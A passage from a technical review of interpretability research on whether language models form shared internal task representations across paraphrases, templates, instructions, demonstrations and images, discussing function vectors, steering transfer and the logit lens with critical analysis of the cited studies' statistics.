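They recorded the model's state at the end of the third example. For each puzzle, they averaged this state over eight sets of examples, then centred the results. They measured the probability that a puzzle's state is closer to that of a puzzle with the same action than to that of a puzzle with a different action, so chance is 50%.

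In Qwen3.5-27B, the internal states for puzzles grouped mainly by layout in the early layers. Separation by action rose from 61.6% at the start to 73.4% at layer 39, where separation by layout was 62.5%. Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so Mondorf and colleagues repeated the analysis, comparing only puzzles with similar visual features. The peak fell to 71.6%. The visual features alone gave about 60% under the same conditions, so they explain little of the result.

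These percentages show a tendency but are far from showing that each action has a common representation. Averaging over eight example sets also removes variation that a single prompt would have. Qwen3.5-27B grouped the puzzles by action even though it answered all ten test questions correctly for only 23% of them.

Convergence can also continue after the prompt ends, while a model writes out its reasoning. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, using QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the model rearranges blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. They also used renamed versions that keep the rules but replace the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". Accuracy fell from 96%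 to 35% on one renamed version.

The researchers made 15 renamed versions of Blocksworld. They left one out of the analysis of internal states, a version that used random strings and that the model recognised as Blocksworld. For the other 14, they took stretches of 100 tokens throughout the reasoning, averaged the model's states wherever an action's name appeared in each stretch, and centred the averages across actions. They could then compare the states for "attack" in one version with those for the word that meant "pick up" in another.

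The vectors for matching actions became more similar across versions as the reasoning went on, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens. The similarity between different actions also became increasingly negative, which Kharlapenko and colleagues take as a sign that the model was distinguishing between them. But this adds little to the first finding, because centring makes the vectors for the actions add up to zero, so when matching actions become more similar, the others have to become less similar overall.

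On the original puzzle, too, the model's states had almost no similarity to the shared encoding at first and moved towards it as the model reasoned, even though "pick up" already had its ordinary meaning. The states of the base model from which QwQ-32B was trained changed in much the same way when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning, so convergence seems to depend more on having a long text to work from than on special training for reasoning.

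Some evidence suggests that the shared encoding affects performance. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from late in successful solutions and added them early in the reasoning on other puzzles. Accuracy improved, most of all with vectors averaged across the renamed versions, which suggests that the average kept useful information about the actions. Random vectors also helped when added in early layers, perhaps by weakening the misleading meanings of the words. The vectors from successful solutions did better than random ones from about layer 20 onward.

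The study covers one model and one kind of puzzle. Renaming changes a prompt much more drastically than paraphrasing does, since nobody would take "attack" to mean "pick up" without reading the rules. The vectors also represent actions within a task, not the task as a whole. But if the same thing happens with paraphrases, comparing states at the end of the prompt would underestimate how much the states for two wordings converge in a model that reasons before it answers.

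### The choice of tokens

The result can also depend on which tokens researchers examine. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) compared a 609-word description of an AI agent with seven paraphrases of it and with seven descriptions of other agents. The table gives the mean cosine distance (one minus the cosine) in layer 8 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| State used | Among the original and its paraphrases | Between these and other agents |
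|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.0106 | 0.0260 |
| Last token only | 0.234 | 0.238 |

The averaged states of the paraphrases were clearly closer to each other than to those of the other descriptions, but the last-token states showed no significant difference. Vasilenko suggests that the last token mainly reflects the model's prediction of what comes next, while information about the whole document is spread over many positions.

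Averaged states could be similar just because paraphrases share a subject and much of their vocabulary, even if the model had formed no common representation of what the agent should do. The contrast also comes from paraphrases of a single document, so it does not show that averaging is generally better.

### What a similarity score can establish

If the internal states for two paraphrases are much more alike than either is to the state for a different task in the same format, the model has encoded some task information in a common form. Later layers could use that information in the same way for both paraphrases, but the similarity score doesn't show that they do. Mondorf and colleagues make this point about their own results, which they describe as correlational.

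Opiełka and colleagues provide evidence that the heads with the most similar outputs across formats need not be the ones with the largest effects on the model's output. In Llama 3.1 70B, they repeated the patching test that ranks heads for function vectors, but patched each head's output from a prompt in one format into a prompt in another. In every combination of formats, the heads with the largest effects included some of the function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads, whose outputs are more similar across formats.

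Inserting the strongest head's output from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. Function vectors from these two formats are nearly orthogonal, but this component still worked in the other format. In the opposite direction, the largest effect was only 0.02, possibly because a multiple-choice answer also requires the model to match a word with its letter.

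Opiełka and colleagues argue that a concept shared across formats should appear as a common direction, which near-orthogonality would rule out. The earlier example with a cosine of 0.1 shows why this may be too strong. Two nearly orthogonal states can still share a small component that later layers use, which would explain the successful transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended prompts. The transfer could also occur if later layers respond in the same way to several unrelated directions, and the cosine alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

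Tests of three rewordings in each of two models suggest that paraphrasing an instruction changes the internal states much less than changing its format does, at least beyond the early layers. To find out whether the remaining differences matter, researchers have to swap the states between paraphrases and check whether the answers change, as they have done with vectors taken from different templates.

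## Whether instructions and examples use the same attention heads

Two prompts can also share a task representation in the sense that the same attention heads produce it. The most direct study compares instructions with demonstrations, which differ more than two paraphrases do. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether "Map a country to its capital city" engages the same heads as a list of countries with their capitals. Most of the heads with the largest effects differed between instructions and demonstrations, but the two sets overlapped far more than random sets would.

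### Building a function vector from instructions

Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their effect in prompts with shuffled answers, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the whole instruction with uninformative text. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Show a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, examples of a task and ask it for ten prompts that might help a smaller model. Repeat this 20 times and remove duplicates. Do it once for prompts of up to ten words and once with no limit on length.
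2. From each set, keep the five instructions that give the smaller model its highest accuracy.
3. Average each head's output over 100 prompts, 20 for each instruction.
4. Replace the instruction with uninformative text and measure each head's causal indirect effect.
5. Rank the heads by their average effect across tasks, instruction lengths and kinds of uninformative text. Build each task's function vector from the top 20.

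There were three kinds of uninformative text, and each replacement had roughly the same length and probability under the model as the original instruction.

| Kind of text | How the researchers made it | Replacement for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Sample tokens about as probable in their place as those of the instruction | "Success bearings line example" |
| Natural text | Take the opening of a passage from Wikipedia | "In normal gas exchange" |
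| Another task | Take an instruction written for a different task | "Change to past state" |

The instruction prompts and the demonstration prompts both had "Q:" before the query and "A:" after it. Because both ended with the same token, the last token can't explain any difference between the two.

The study covered 50 datasets, most of them from Todd and colleagues, and 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It concentrated on the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. The base versions were trained only to predict text, while the Instruct versions were trained further to follow instructions, a stage called post-training.

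### How well the instruction vectors work

Davidson and colleagues added the instruction vectors about a third of the way through the layers, to prompts that contained only the query. In the best models, average accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. This is a substantial effect, but real instructions did much better:

| Model | Query alone | Average over the five best instructions | Best instruction |
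|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.3% | 71.1% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10.7% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8% | 76.7% | 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.7% | 85.1% | 88.7% |

Wording still mattered among the five best instructions, since the best one beat their average by 3 to 5.5 percentage points.

Both types of vector worked best in the setting they came from. Instruction vectors performed poorly on prompts with shuffled demonstrations. Demonstration vectors also did worse on prompts without demonstrations, though their performance dropped less.

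Adding an instruction vector and a demonstration vector together usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two carry different information, but adding two vectors can also make the intervention stronger, which could itself raise accuracy. To test this, they added the same vector twice. For some models and settings, this worked as well as adding both vectors, or better, though less often when the prompt was of the other kind or when they chose the best layer for each model. Some of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger intervention, and the experiment doesn't establish how much comes from different information.

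### How many heads the two kinds of prompt share

The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations shared seven heads in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and four in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. At least 13 heads in each set were absent from the other, so Davidson and colleagues call the sets mostly distinct.

Whether four or seven shared heads is a small number depends on how many heads two random sets of 20 would share. If a model has N heads, each head in the first set has a 20/N chance of being in the second, so the expected overlap is 20 × 20/N.

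| Model | Heads | Expected overlap | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, both versions | 28 layers × 24 = 672 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both versions | 32 layers × 32 = 1,024 | 0.39 | 4 |

The two sets of heads are mostly distinct, but the observed overlaps are 10 to 12 times what chance predicts. Two random sets of 20 heads would share four or more about once in 2,400 draws if chosen from 1,024 heads, and seven or more less than once in a million draws if chosen from 672.

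Random sets are a weak baseline, however, because most heads have almost no effect in these tests. In the four main models, the median head changed the probability of the right answer by about 0.00001 or less, while the top 20 heads changed it by 0.003 to 0.026 on average. If only 100 of the 1,024 heads had a noticeable effect, two random sets of 20 from those 100 would share four heads on average, the number observed. The overlap could then mean only that both kinds of prompt depend on the small part of the model that is active at the last token.

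Counting only the top 20 heads may also understate how much the two kinds of prompt share, because the effects of instructions were spread over more heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 demonstration heads had 4.8 times the average effect of the top 20 instruction heads, and the ratio fell to 3.4 for the top 100. When many heads have similar small effects, slight changes in the measurements can decide which of them make the top 20. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, reach a somewhat different conclusion, that models represent instructions in a fairly localised way.

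The uninformative prompts may also explain some of the difference. Shuffled demonstrations still show what kind of answer is expected, such as a city, while unrelated text does not. A head that only signals "answer with a city" could have a large effect in the instruction test and little effect in the demonstration test. The three kinds of uninformative text led to the selection of similar heads, which suggests that the choice among them matters little, but none includes the possible answers.

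Davidson and colleagues also selected one set of heads for all the tasks together, which can hide how far instructions and demonstrations use the same heads on any one task. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that in most of the models it tested, the top function-vector heads for recalling stored knowledge did not necessarily overlap with those for understanding a given text. Yang and colleagues compared instructions and demonstrations task by task, looking for heads whose output names the task, and found that the two shared 73% of such heads on average.

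### Using one set of heads with the other's activations

Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors. They selected heads using instructions but summed those heads' average outputs on demonstration prompts, then did the reverse. If the model used the same mechanism for both kinds of prompt, both mixtures should work about equally well.

Both mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors, but in most cases combining instruction heads with demonstration outputs lost less accuracy than combining demonstration heads with instruction outputs. Vectors built from the heads with the smallest or most negative effects did no better than adding no vector, so the mixtures would not have worked with just any set of heads.

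Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions rely on heads that play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions. They support this with the average effect of each set of heads under each kind of prompt. These are the figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Heads selected with | Effect in demonstration prompts | Effect in instruction prompts |
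|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Effects are larger overall in demonstration prompts, so comparing each number with the highest one in its column is fairer than comparing 0.0037 with 0.0019 directly, as the argument does. Instruction heads have 25% of the effect of demonstration heads in demonstration prompts, and demonstration heads have 28% of the effect of instruction heads in instruction prompts. By this measure, the asymmetry disappears in this model and reverses in the other three. In the base Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the shares are 21% and 50%.

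Davidson and colleagues reply to a similar worry by noting that the median head has a larger effect in instruction prompts. But the median head has almost no effect in either kind of prompt, so it is a poor guide to the size of the top heads' effects. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is better evidence for the asymmetry, though that accuracy could also arise if outputs recorded on demonstration prompts carry a stronger task signal, regardless of which heads produced them.

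### The effect of post-training

Instruction vectors worked much better in post-trained models than in base models, while demonstration vectors worked in both. In the base Llama models, the heads selected only for instructions were several layers deeper on average than those selected only for demonstrations. After post-training, these two groups were at almost the same depth, but instructions and demonstrations still shared no more heads than before.

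Davidson and colleagues could see when the change occurs in OLMo 2, a family of openly released models, because its developers published a version from each stage of post-training. The instruction vectors improved after the first stage, which trains the model on example responses, and again after the second, which trains it on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference.

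Base models seem able to follow instructions even though their function vectors are weak. With its five best instructions, the base OLMo model averaged 82% accuracy, and the later versions averaged 83% to 84%. The vectors improved while accuracy hardly changed, so the base model must represent these tasks in some form that the method captures poorly. A weak function vector is therefore not good evidence that a model lacks a task representation.

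Instruction vectors from post-trained models also worked in three of the base models, in some cases nearly as well as in the post-trained models. This suggests that the later layers of those base models could already use these vectors, and that post-training mainly changed how the models produce them from instructions. In the base Llama 3.2 models, the transferred vectors had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

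### What the study leaves open

Davidson and colleagues did not find a common representation using function vectors, but they acknowledge that one could exist in a form this method misses. They note that the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, which copy the whole residual stream at one token, might give a different result.

Some evidence for this comes from models that take images. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar report a task vector that stays the same whether the prompt contains examples or an instruction.

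The tasks were also short and simple. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification datasets because the generated instructions often did not specify the answer format. They used models of at most 8 billion parameters, one query template and one random seed.

### How prompts change the encoding of the input

Instructions and demonstrations also affect the model's encoding of the input text differently. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) gave base models sentences to classify into five emotions. One prompt described the task as classification and listed the categories. Another gave labelled example sentences. The third, a control, contained only the sentence to classify.

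The internal states for all the sentences in one category form a cloud of points. Kirsanov and colleagues measured manifold capacity, which is how easily flat boundaries can separate the five clouds. They measured it for both the average state over the sentence's own tokens and the state at the last token of the prompt.

In the early and middle layers, demonstrations made the sentence states much easier to separate, while the instruction changed them little. At the last token, both prompts improved separation over the control, and demonstrations improved it more. The instruction nevertheless gave higher accuracy than prompts with five or fewer demonstrations. Kirsanov and colleagues' explanation is that, with few demonstrations, the model separates the categories well but its output layer often maps them to the wrong words.

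This agrees with Davidson and colleagues' conclusion that instructions and examples work differently inside the model. However, the difference in the sentence states may have little to do with the task. Mismatching the labels, for example by labeling joyful sentences "Anger", left the geometry of these states almost unchanged. Demonstrations of an unrelated task, such as identifying a sentence's topic, also made emotions easier to separate in the middle layers, though less so. Much of the effect seems to come from showing the model similar sentences, which an instruction does not do.

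Manifold capacity also poorly predicts whether the model performs the task. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on the examples in the prompt, but the separation of the categories at the last token of the final layer hardly varied.

Instructions can still change a text's encoding a good deal. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* found that instructions consistently reshaped the states towards the structure of the requested task. This fits the results of Kirsanov and colleagues if the change happens mainly at the last token, where they also found a clear effect of instructions.

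### What the instruction vectors imply about paraphrases

Davidson and colleagues average over five wordings to compute their instruction vectors, so they assume without testing that the wordings rely on the same heads. Suppose one head raises the probability of the right answer by 0.02 under all five wordings, and another raises it by 0.10 under one wording and has no effect under the other four. Both have an average effect of 0.02 and receive the same rank, although only the first is shared by the paraphrases. The paper breaks its rankings down by instruction length and by kind of uninformative text, but gives no results for individual instructions.

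Some of the generated instructions are not paraphrases of each other, either. For the task of picking the abstract concept from a list of objects, they include "Select the word that is not a noun" and "Determine the word in the list that is a verb or an action", which differ in meaning. Keeping the five most accurate instructions probably removes many of the poor ones, but two instructions can produce the same answers on a dataset and still describe different tasks.

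The best evidence about rewording comes from comparing short and long instructions. A short instruction for antonyms is "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite", while the long ones explain the task in a sentence or more. Davidson and colleagues identified nearly the same heads with short and long instructions. They also compared the average outputs of the heads that instructions share with demonstrations. These outputs were more similar between short and long instructions than between either and demonstrations, as we would expect if rewordings of an instruction converge more than instructions and demonstrations do.

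This evidence is indirect because it compares averages over several wordings, which can look considerably more alike than the individual wordings do. In the earlier example, two paraphrases shared a task component of length 1 but had a cosine of only 0.1, because each also had a wording component of length 3. Averaging five such wordings leaves the task component unchanged but divides the squared length of the wording component by five, so two such averages have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9/5), or about 0.36.

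A direct test would build one function vector for each instruction and compare the vectors. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) builds a vector from a single prompt and tests whether adding it to an uninformative prompt restores performance on the task. Its prompts contain demonstrations, but the same procedure could show whether five separate instructions produce similar, interchangeable vectors.

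## Whether a task vector from one wording works under another

If a task vector from one wording makes a model perform the task under another wording, the later layers can use that vector in both settings, whatever the angle between the two wordings' vectors. Two vectors can be nearly orthogonal and still give later layers the same input, as in the earlier example with a cosine of 0.1.

This test needs two controls. One is the model's accuracy under the second wording without a vector, because the wording may be enough by itself. The other is its accuracy with a vector from a different task, because a vector from any set of worked examples might just get the model to answer in one word. Adding a vector is a weaker test than replacing a state, because the state the second wording produced remains and may encode the task differently.

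### Transfer between templates

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, a preprint by the independent researcher Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf, tests whether task vectors transfer between templates in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It covers 12 short tasks, from antonyms and capitals to spelling a word backwards. Each task has eight templates, two in each of four styles.

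| Style | Example for antonyms |
|---|---|
| Natural | "The opposite of X is" |
| Symbolic | "antonym(X) =" |
| Question | "What is the antonym of X?" |
| Formal | "Antonym relation: X maps to" |

Each ordered pair takes the vector from one template and applies it under another, so there are 8 × 7 = 56 pairs per task, 672 per model and 4,032 in total. Many of the templates are close to paraphrases, but they also differ in their last token and in where the input appears. A few express a slightly different task, such as "X has the opposite meaning of".

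The procedure was as follows:

1. Put 15 queries into a template, each after five demonstrations in the same template, and average the residual stream at the last token.
2. Average the states for the same 15 queries in the same template without demonstrations.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the vector.
4. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at the last token of prompts that contain only a query in a template. Count the answer as right if it appears within the next few tokens, usually five.

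Nadaf calls the result a function vector, although it does not come from selected attention heads. These are the results for the base Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonyms | 20% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capitals | 8% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 56% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
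| Colours of objects | 3% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tenses | 50% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plurals | 45% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capital letters | 7% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter of a word | 17% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

The table leaves out three tasks on which the vectors scored below 10% even in their own template. On the other nine, changing the template lowered scores by about 4 percentage points on average, and the average drop for each of the six models was between 2 and 6 points.

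For some tasks, the loss is more serious as a share of the accuracy the vector added. The Spanish vectors raised accuracy by about 27 points in their own templates but only about 10 points in others, so they lost nearly two-thirds of their benefit. Past-tense vectors lost about a quarter of theirs, and antonym vectors lost none.

Whether two templates shared a style made no detectable difference to transfer. In the base Llama model, transfer averaged 42.4% between templates of the same style and 43.8% between templates of different styles, and the difference was not significant in any of the six models. Only 8 of the 56 pairs for each task share a style, so the test could miss a small effect, but pairs with the same style did not average higher in any model.

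Some templates produced much better vectors than others. For antonyms, the vector from "Given the word X, the antonym is" reached 92% accuracy in its own template, while the vector from "X has the opposite meaning of" reached 10%. Across the six models, a vector's accuracy in its own template correlated with its accuracy in other templates at 0.80 to 0.93. Nadaf concludes that transfer fails mainly because the source vector is weak, and less because the two templates are incompatible.

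The correlation may overstate the effect of template quality because it pools all the tasks. A model that is good at plurals and bad at synonyms will score higher on plurals both within and across templates, which produces a correlation even if template quality has no effect. Calculating the correlation within each task would separate the effect of template quality from differences between tasks.

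A smaller test swapped whole residual-stream states between a run steered with the matching template's vector and a run steered with a vector from another template. For past tenses and plurals, the swap gave perfect accuracy at some layer in most of the models. For English to Spanish, accuracy after the swap never exceeded 20%, even though vectors for this task scored about 80% to 90% in their own templates. High steering accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee interchangeable states.

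### What the vectors leave out

These vectors come from demonstrations set in a template, so the experiment does not isolate paraphrases of an instruction. Subtracting the state without demonstrations from the state with them also removes whatever the template contributes to both, including any encoding of its instruction, and leaves what the demonstrations add. For example, if the template contributes 3 to the first number of both states and the demonstrations add 2 to the second number, the states are (3, 2) with demonstrations and (3, 0) without, and the vector is (0, 2).

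The receiving templates also name the task. A base model given "What is the antonym of hot?" may identify the task correctly and still continue with another question instead of an answer. A vector that only makes the model answer briefly could then raise the score, and it would transfer well between templates because it isn't specific to any wording or task. The baselines, a query alone and a query after five demonstrations, don't rule this out, but adding the plurals vector to an antonym prompt would test for it.

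Other work gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) reports that models are easier to steer towards some answer positions or tokens than others. It warns that some vectors may work only when incidental features of the prompt template are present. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that steering intended to correct a model's reasoning often made it favour certain labels in general instead.

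The reported scores are also the best over all the layers and strengths tried. For Llama, there were at least 16 × 8 = 128 combinations, with 50 test queries for each template. If every combination had a true accuracy of 50% and the results were independent, the best would score about 68% by luck. Results at neighbouring layers and strengths are far from independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The inflation affects scores both within and between templates, so the difference between the two is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

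### Simpson's paradox in the cosines

An earlier study of three tasks had suggested that similar vectors transfer worse than dissimilar ones. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, Nadaf found a correlation of −0.572 between the cosine similarity of two templates' vectors and transfer accuracy. Nadaf submitted the write-up to the forum LessWrong, which rejected it as not quite meeting its bar for new users.

The negative correlation was an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. Here is an invented case with two tasks and three pairs of templates for each:

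| Task | Cosine of the two vectors | Transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.3 | 80% |
| Antonyms | 0.4 | 85% |
| Antonyms | 0.5 | 90% |
| Capital letters | 0.7 | 0% |
| Capital letters | 0.8 | 5% |
| Capital letters | 0.9 | 10% |

Within each task, pairs with a higher cosine transfer better, with a correlation of exactly +1. Across all six pairs, the correlation is −0.88 because the vectors barely work on the task with the higher cosines.

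In the three-task study, vectors for capitalising a word scored 0% in their own template in the base model, and vectors for reversing the sentiment of a text scored 2%. The negative correlation in the pooled data mostly reflected the difference between these two tasks and the third, where the vectors worked. Within each task, the correlation was near zero or positive.

With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across the six models and was 0.01 in the base Llama model. Capitalising a word, which had failed completely in the earlier study, reached 41% in the later one. The earlier study used some of the same template forms for different tasks, while the later one used separate templates for each task, so the failure may have been due more to the templates than to the task.

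Nadaf then found that the task alone explained between 40% and 58.5% of the variance in transfer accuracy, depending on the model, and that cosine added at most 1.1 percentage points.

Cosine can add little explained variance even when it predicts accuracy well. In the invented table, the task alone explains 99% of the variance, so cosine can add only one percentage point even though it predicts accuracy perfectly within each task. The real data had much more variance left to explain, and cosine accounted for at most about 2% of it. This is much stronger evidence that cosine predicts transfer poorly.

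Cosine similarity may still be useful for particular tasks. The regression fits a single slope for cosine across all tasks, but the correlations within tasks differed, reaching +0.59 for the object-colour task in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. The analysis also seems to count each pair of templates once per layer, since it has more than 10,000 data points per model but only 672 pairs. Layers where steering has little effect could therefore hide a relation at the most effective layer. And because every cosine compares two vectors for the same task, the result doesn't show whether cosine can distinguish one task from another.

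### Tasks that steering reaches but decoding does not

Nadaf had expected steering to fail when the model did not have the answer internally. To check for the answer, Nadaf ran the model without a vector and used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer to score possible next tokens. Nadaf then checked whether the first token of the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens.

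The study counted a task as decodable in a model if the logit lens found the answer for more than 10% of queries at the best layer, and as steerable if the task vectors scored above 10% in their own templates. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both, 10 were steerable but not decodable, 3 were decodable but not steerable, and 1 was neither. The most striking case was capitals in the base Llama model, where steering reached 88% with the best template but the logit lens found the answer only 5.6% of the time.

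The vectors were also hard to read. Past-tense vectors steered some models with over 90% accuracy, but the output step turned them into fragments such as "deo" and "aday". Nadaf interprets the vectors as instructions to carry out a computation, which fits the earlier argument that later layers must work out the answer. The vectors worked best in early layers, many layers before the answer became decodable.

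The gap between steering and decoding is less surprising than it looks, because the logit lens was applied to runs without a vector. In those runs the base Llama model named only 8% of capitals correctly, so there was often no correct answer to find. A small neural network trained to extract the answer from the same states succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases. In 3 of the other 5, the task was naming an object's colour, and a network trained on randomly reassigned answers did at least as well, so the test is uninformative there.

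Part of the gap may come from the scoring. In the last layer, the logit lens gives essentially the model's own prediction for the next token. But when Nadaf applied it to steered runs on capitals in the base Llama model, it found the answer at most 7.8% of the time. One explanation is that the model wrote other text before the capital, which would count as correct for steering but not for decoding. The first-letter task has a related problem, because a model that just repeats the input word "apple" has produced an "a". The instruction-tuned Gemma model scored 15% on this task with five demonstrations and 75% with a vector, which is odd if the scoring works properly.

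The paper also claims that steering did at least as well as the logit lens for every task in every model, but its detailed results include exceptions. In the base Mistral model, for instance, the lens found 100% of the Spanish translations and steering produced 92%.

### Different directions with the same effect

The steering vectors that Braun and colleagues built from seven types of prompt are a clearer case of different directions. They used the vectors to steer Llama-2-7B-chat towards or away from 36 behaviours, each with its own set of two-choice questions. The prompt types differed in whether they included an instruction, five demonstrations or the answer itself, so the comparison is broader than one between paraphrases. The researchers tested all the vectors on the same plain prompts, which makes this a transfer test.

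Vectors from different types of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, even when they came from the same questions. Repeated samples of 200 to 500 examples with one type of prompt gave vectors with cosines above 0.99, so sampling error does not explain the differences. Yet the types performed similarly on each behaviour, all doing better or worse on the same ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's later thesis, concludes that the different prompts yield different linear approximations of one underlying representation of the behaviour.

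That reading is plausible, but the vectors could also produce similar effects by pushing the model towards the same answer for different reasons. For about a third of the test questions, the effect went in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

In a more extreme case that Nadaf cites, researchers found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code. Two orthogonal vectors can have the same effect. For example, if later layers use the sum of two numbers, adding (1, 0) does the same as adding (0, 1). But with 800 orthogonal vectors, a single shared direction can account for only a little of each. If they all have the same cosine with that direction, that cosine can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Either the vectors would have to be very long to have much effect through the shared direction, or later layers would have to respond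 to many directions in the same way. Because the researchers searched for such vectors, the result shows what later layers can respond to but is weak evidence about the vectors that ordinary prompts produce.

The Bau Lab, a research group, describes related experiments by Lucchetti and Guha on models that predict types in programs. Edits that preserved a program's meaning could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, and steering could restore the correct one. Vectors computed from Python also corrected errors in TypeScript, and vice versa. The edits reworded the program, not the task, but the results show that a model can fail under a new wording while still having a mechanism that gives the right answer.

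### Transfer between text and images

Luo and colleagues tested transfer from text to images. They gave models five text examples of a task, such as "Greece: Athens", and recorded the state at the token before the next answer. They then patched this state into a run that contained only an image, such as one representing a country. The six tasks included naming capitals, currencies and the young of animals. The researchers chose the layer on separate validation data, so the results are not inflated by picking the best of many layers on the test data.

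| Model | Image alone | Text examples in the prompt | Patched state from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0% | 18% | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 51% |

Patching the state scored much higher than always giving the most common answer (14%), and also higher than putting the examples in the prompt, which often led the models to describe the image or repeat the input. The models had formed a usable representation of the task from the text but did not apply it to the image, so poor performance under one form of prompt does not mean the representation is missing.

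In Idefics2, a state taken from a written instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", worked about as well as one taken from five examples. Averaging the two worked better than either, with an 18% improvement over the examples alone. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction supplies a general definition while the examples clarify the form of the answer. If so, the two states are not quite the same representation, contrary to the researchers' claim.

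They also patched instruction states into prompts that already asked for something else. When both the original and the new task were questions about the image, the model attempted the new one 36% of the time, compared with 10% without the patch and 9% when the new instruction was in the system prompt. For creative tasks, such as inventing a book title, the figures were 65%, 8% and 6%. A general push towards short answers could not easily explain these results, because the patched state had to change which task the model attempted. GPT-4o judged whether each answer attempted the new task, not whether it was correct.

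Each of the six main tasks had only one instruction, so the study did not compare paraphrases. Its cosines should also be judged against a baseline. When Idefics2 and the text model it was built on received the same examples, their task vectors had a cosine of 0.89, compared with an average of 0.58 for mismatched vectors.

### Why templates and formats might differ

Vectors mostly still work when the template changes, and even when the query changes from text to an image, but Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors often lose much of their effect between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. This may be because the format changes the kind of token the model has to produce next. In all of Nadaf's antonym templates and in Luo and colleagues' tasks, the model has to produce a word, whether the query is text or an image. In a multiple-choice prompt, it has to produce a bracket or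 a letter. A vector that encodes both the task and the kind of token to produce would therefore work across templates but not across formats.

This is an inference from separate studies, since none varies the wording and the kind of answer independently. It fits the finding that multiple-choice vectors pushed the model towards an opening bracket in prompts that needed a word, and Luo and colleagues' suggestion that examples carry information about the form of the answer.

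It can't be the whole explanation. The function vectors still grouped by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with a word, perhaps because it still had to choose from a list. The methods also differ in that Nadaf's subtraction removes some of what is specific to the template, a step Opiełka and colleagues don't take. Some of the apparent robustness to templates could come from that step.

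An experiment could separate these explanations by using one method to extract vectors from open and multiple-choice questions, each answered either with a word or with a code letter. If transfer depends on the kind of answer token, vectors should transfer between open and multiple-choice prompts that share an answer type. Paraphrases of an instruction usually leave both the format and the kind of answer unchanged, so under either explanation they should behave more like Nadaf's templates than like a change of format. Testing that directly would require states taken from the instructions themselves, without demonstrations.

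## Reading the task in words, and why some wordings fail

Researchers can usually judge a function vector only by its effects, but the output of some attention heads corresponds to words that describe the task. Yang and colleagues looked for such heads in 13 models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 17 tasks such as giving antonyms, naming a country's currency and putting a verb in the past tense. Their study comes closest to a direct test of paraphrase convergence because they recorded the heads' outputs separately under five wordings of an instruction. They also offer an explanation for why some prompts fail.

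### How the logit lens turns a vector into words

In its last step, a language model takes the dot product of the final state at the last token with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the token with the highest logit is the most likely to come next. The logit lens applies the same step to a state from an intermediate layer or to the output of a single attention head.

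For example, suppose a head's output is (3, 1) and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out a normalisation step.

| Token | Stored vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "opposite" | (2, 0) | 6 |
| "pull" | (1, 1) | 4 |
| "city" | (−1, 2) | −1 |

The head's output translates into "opposite", even if that word appears nowhere in the prompt.

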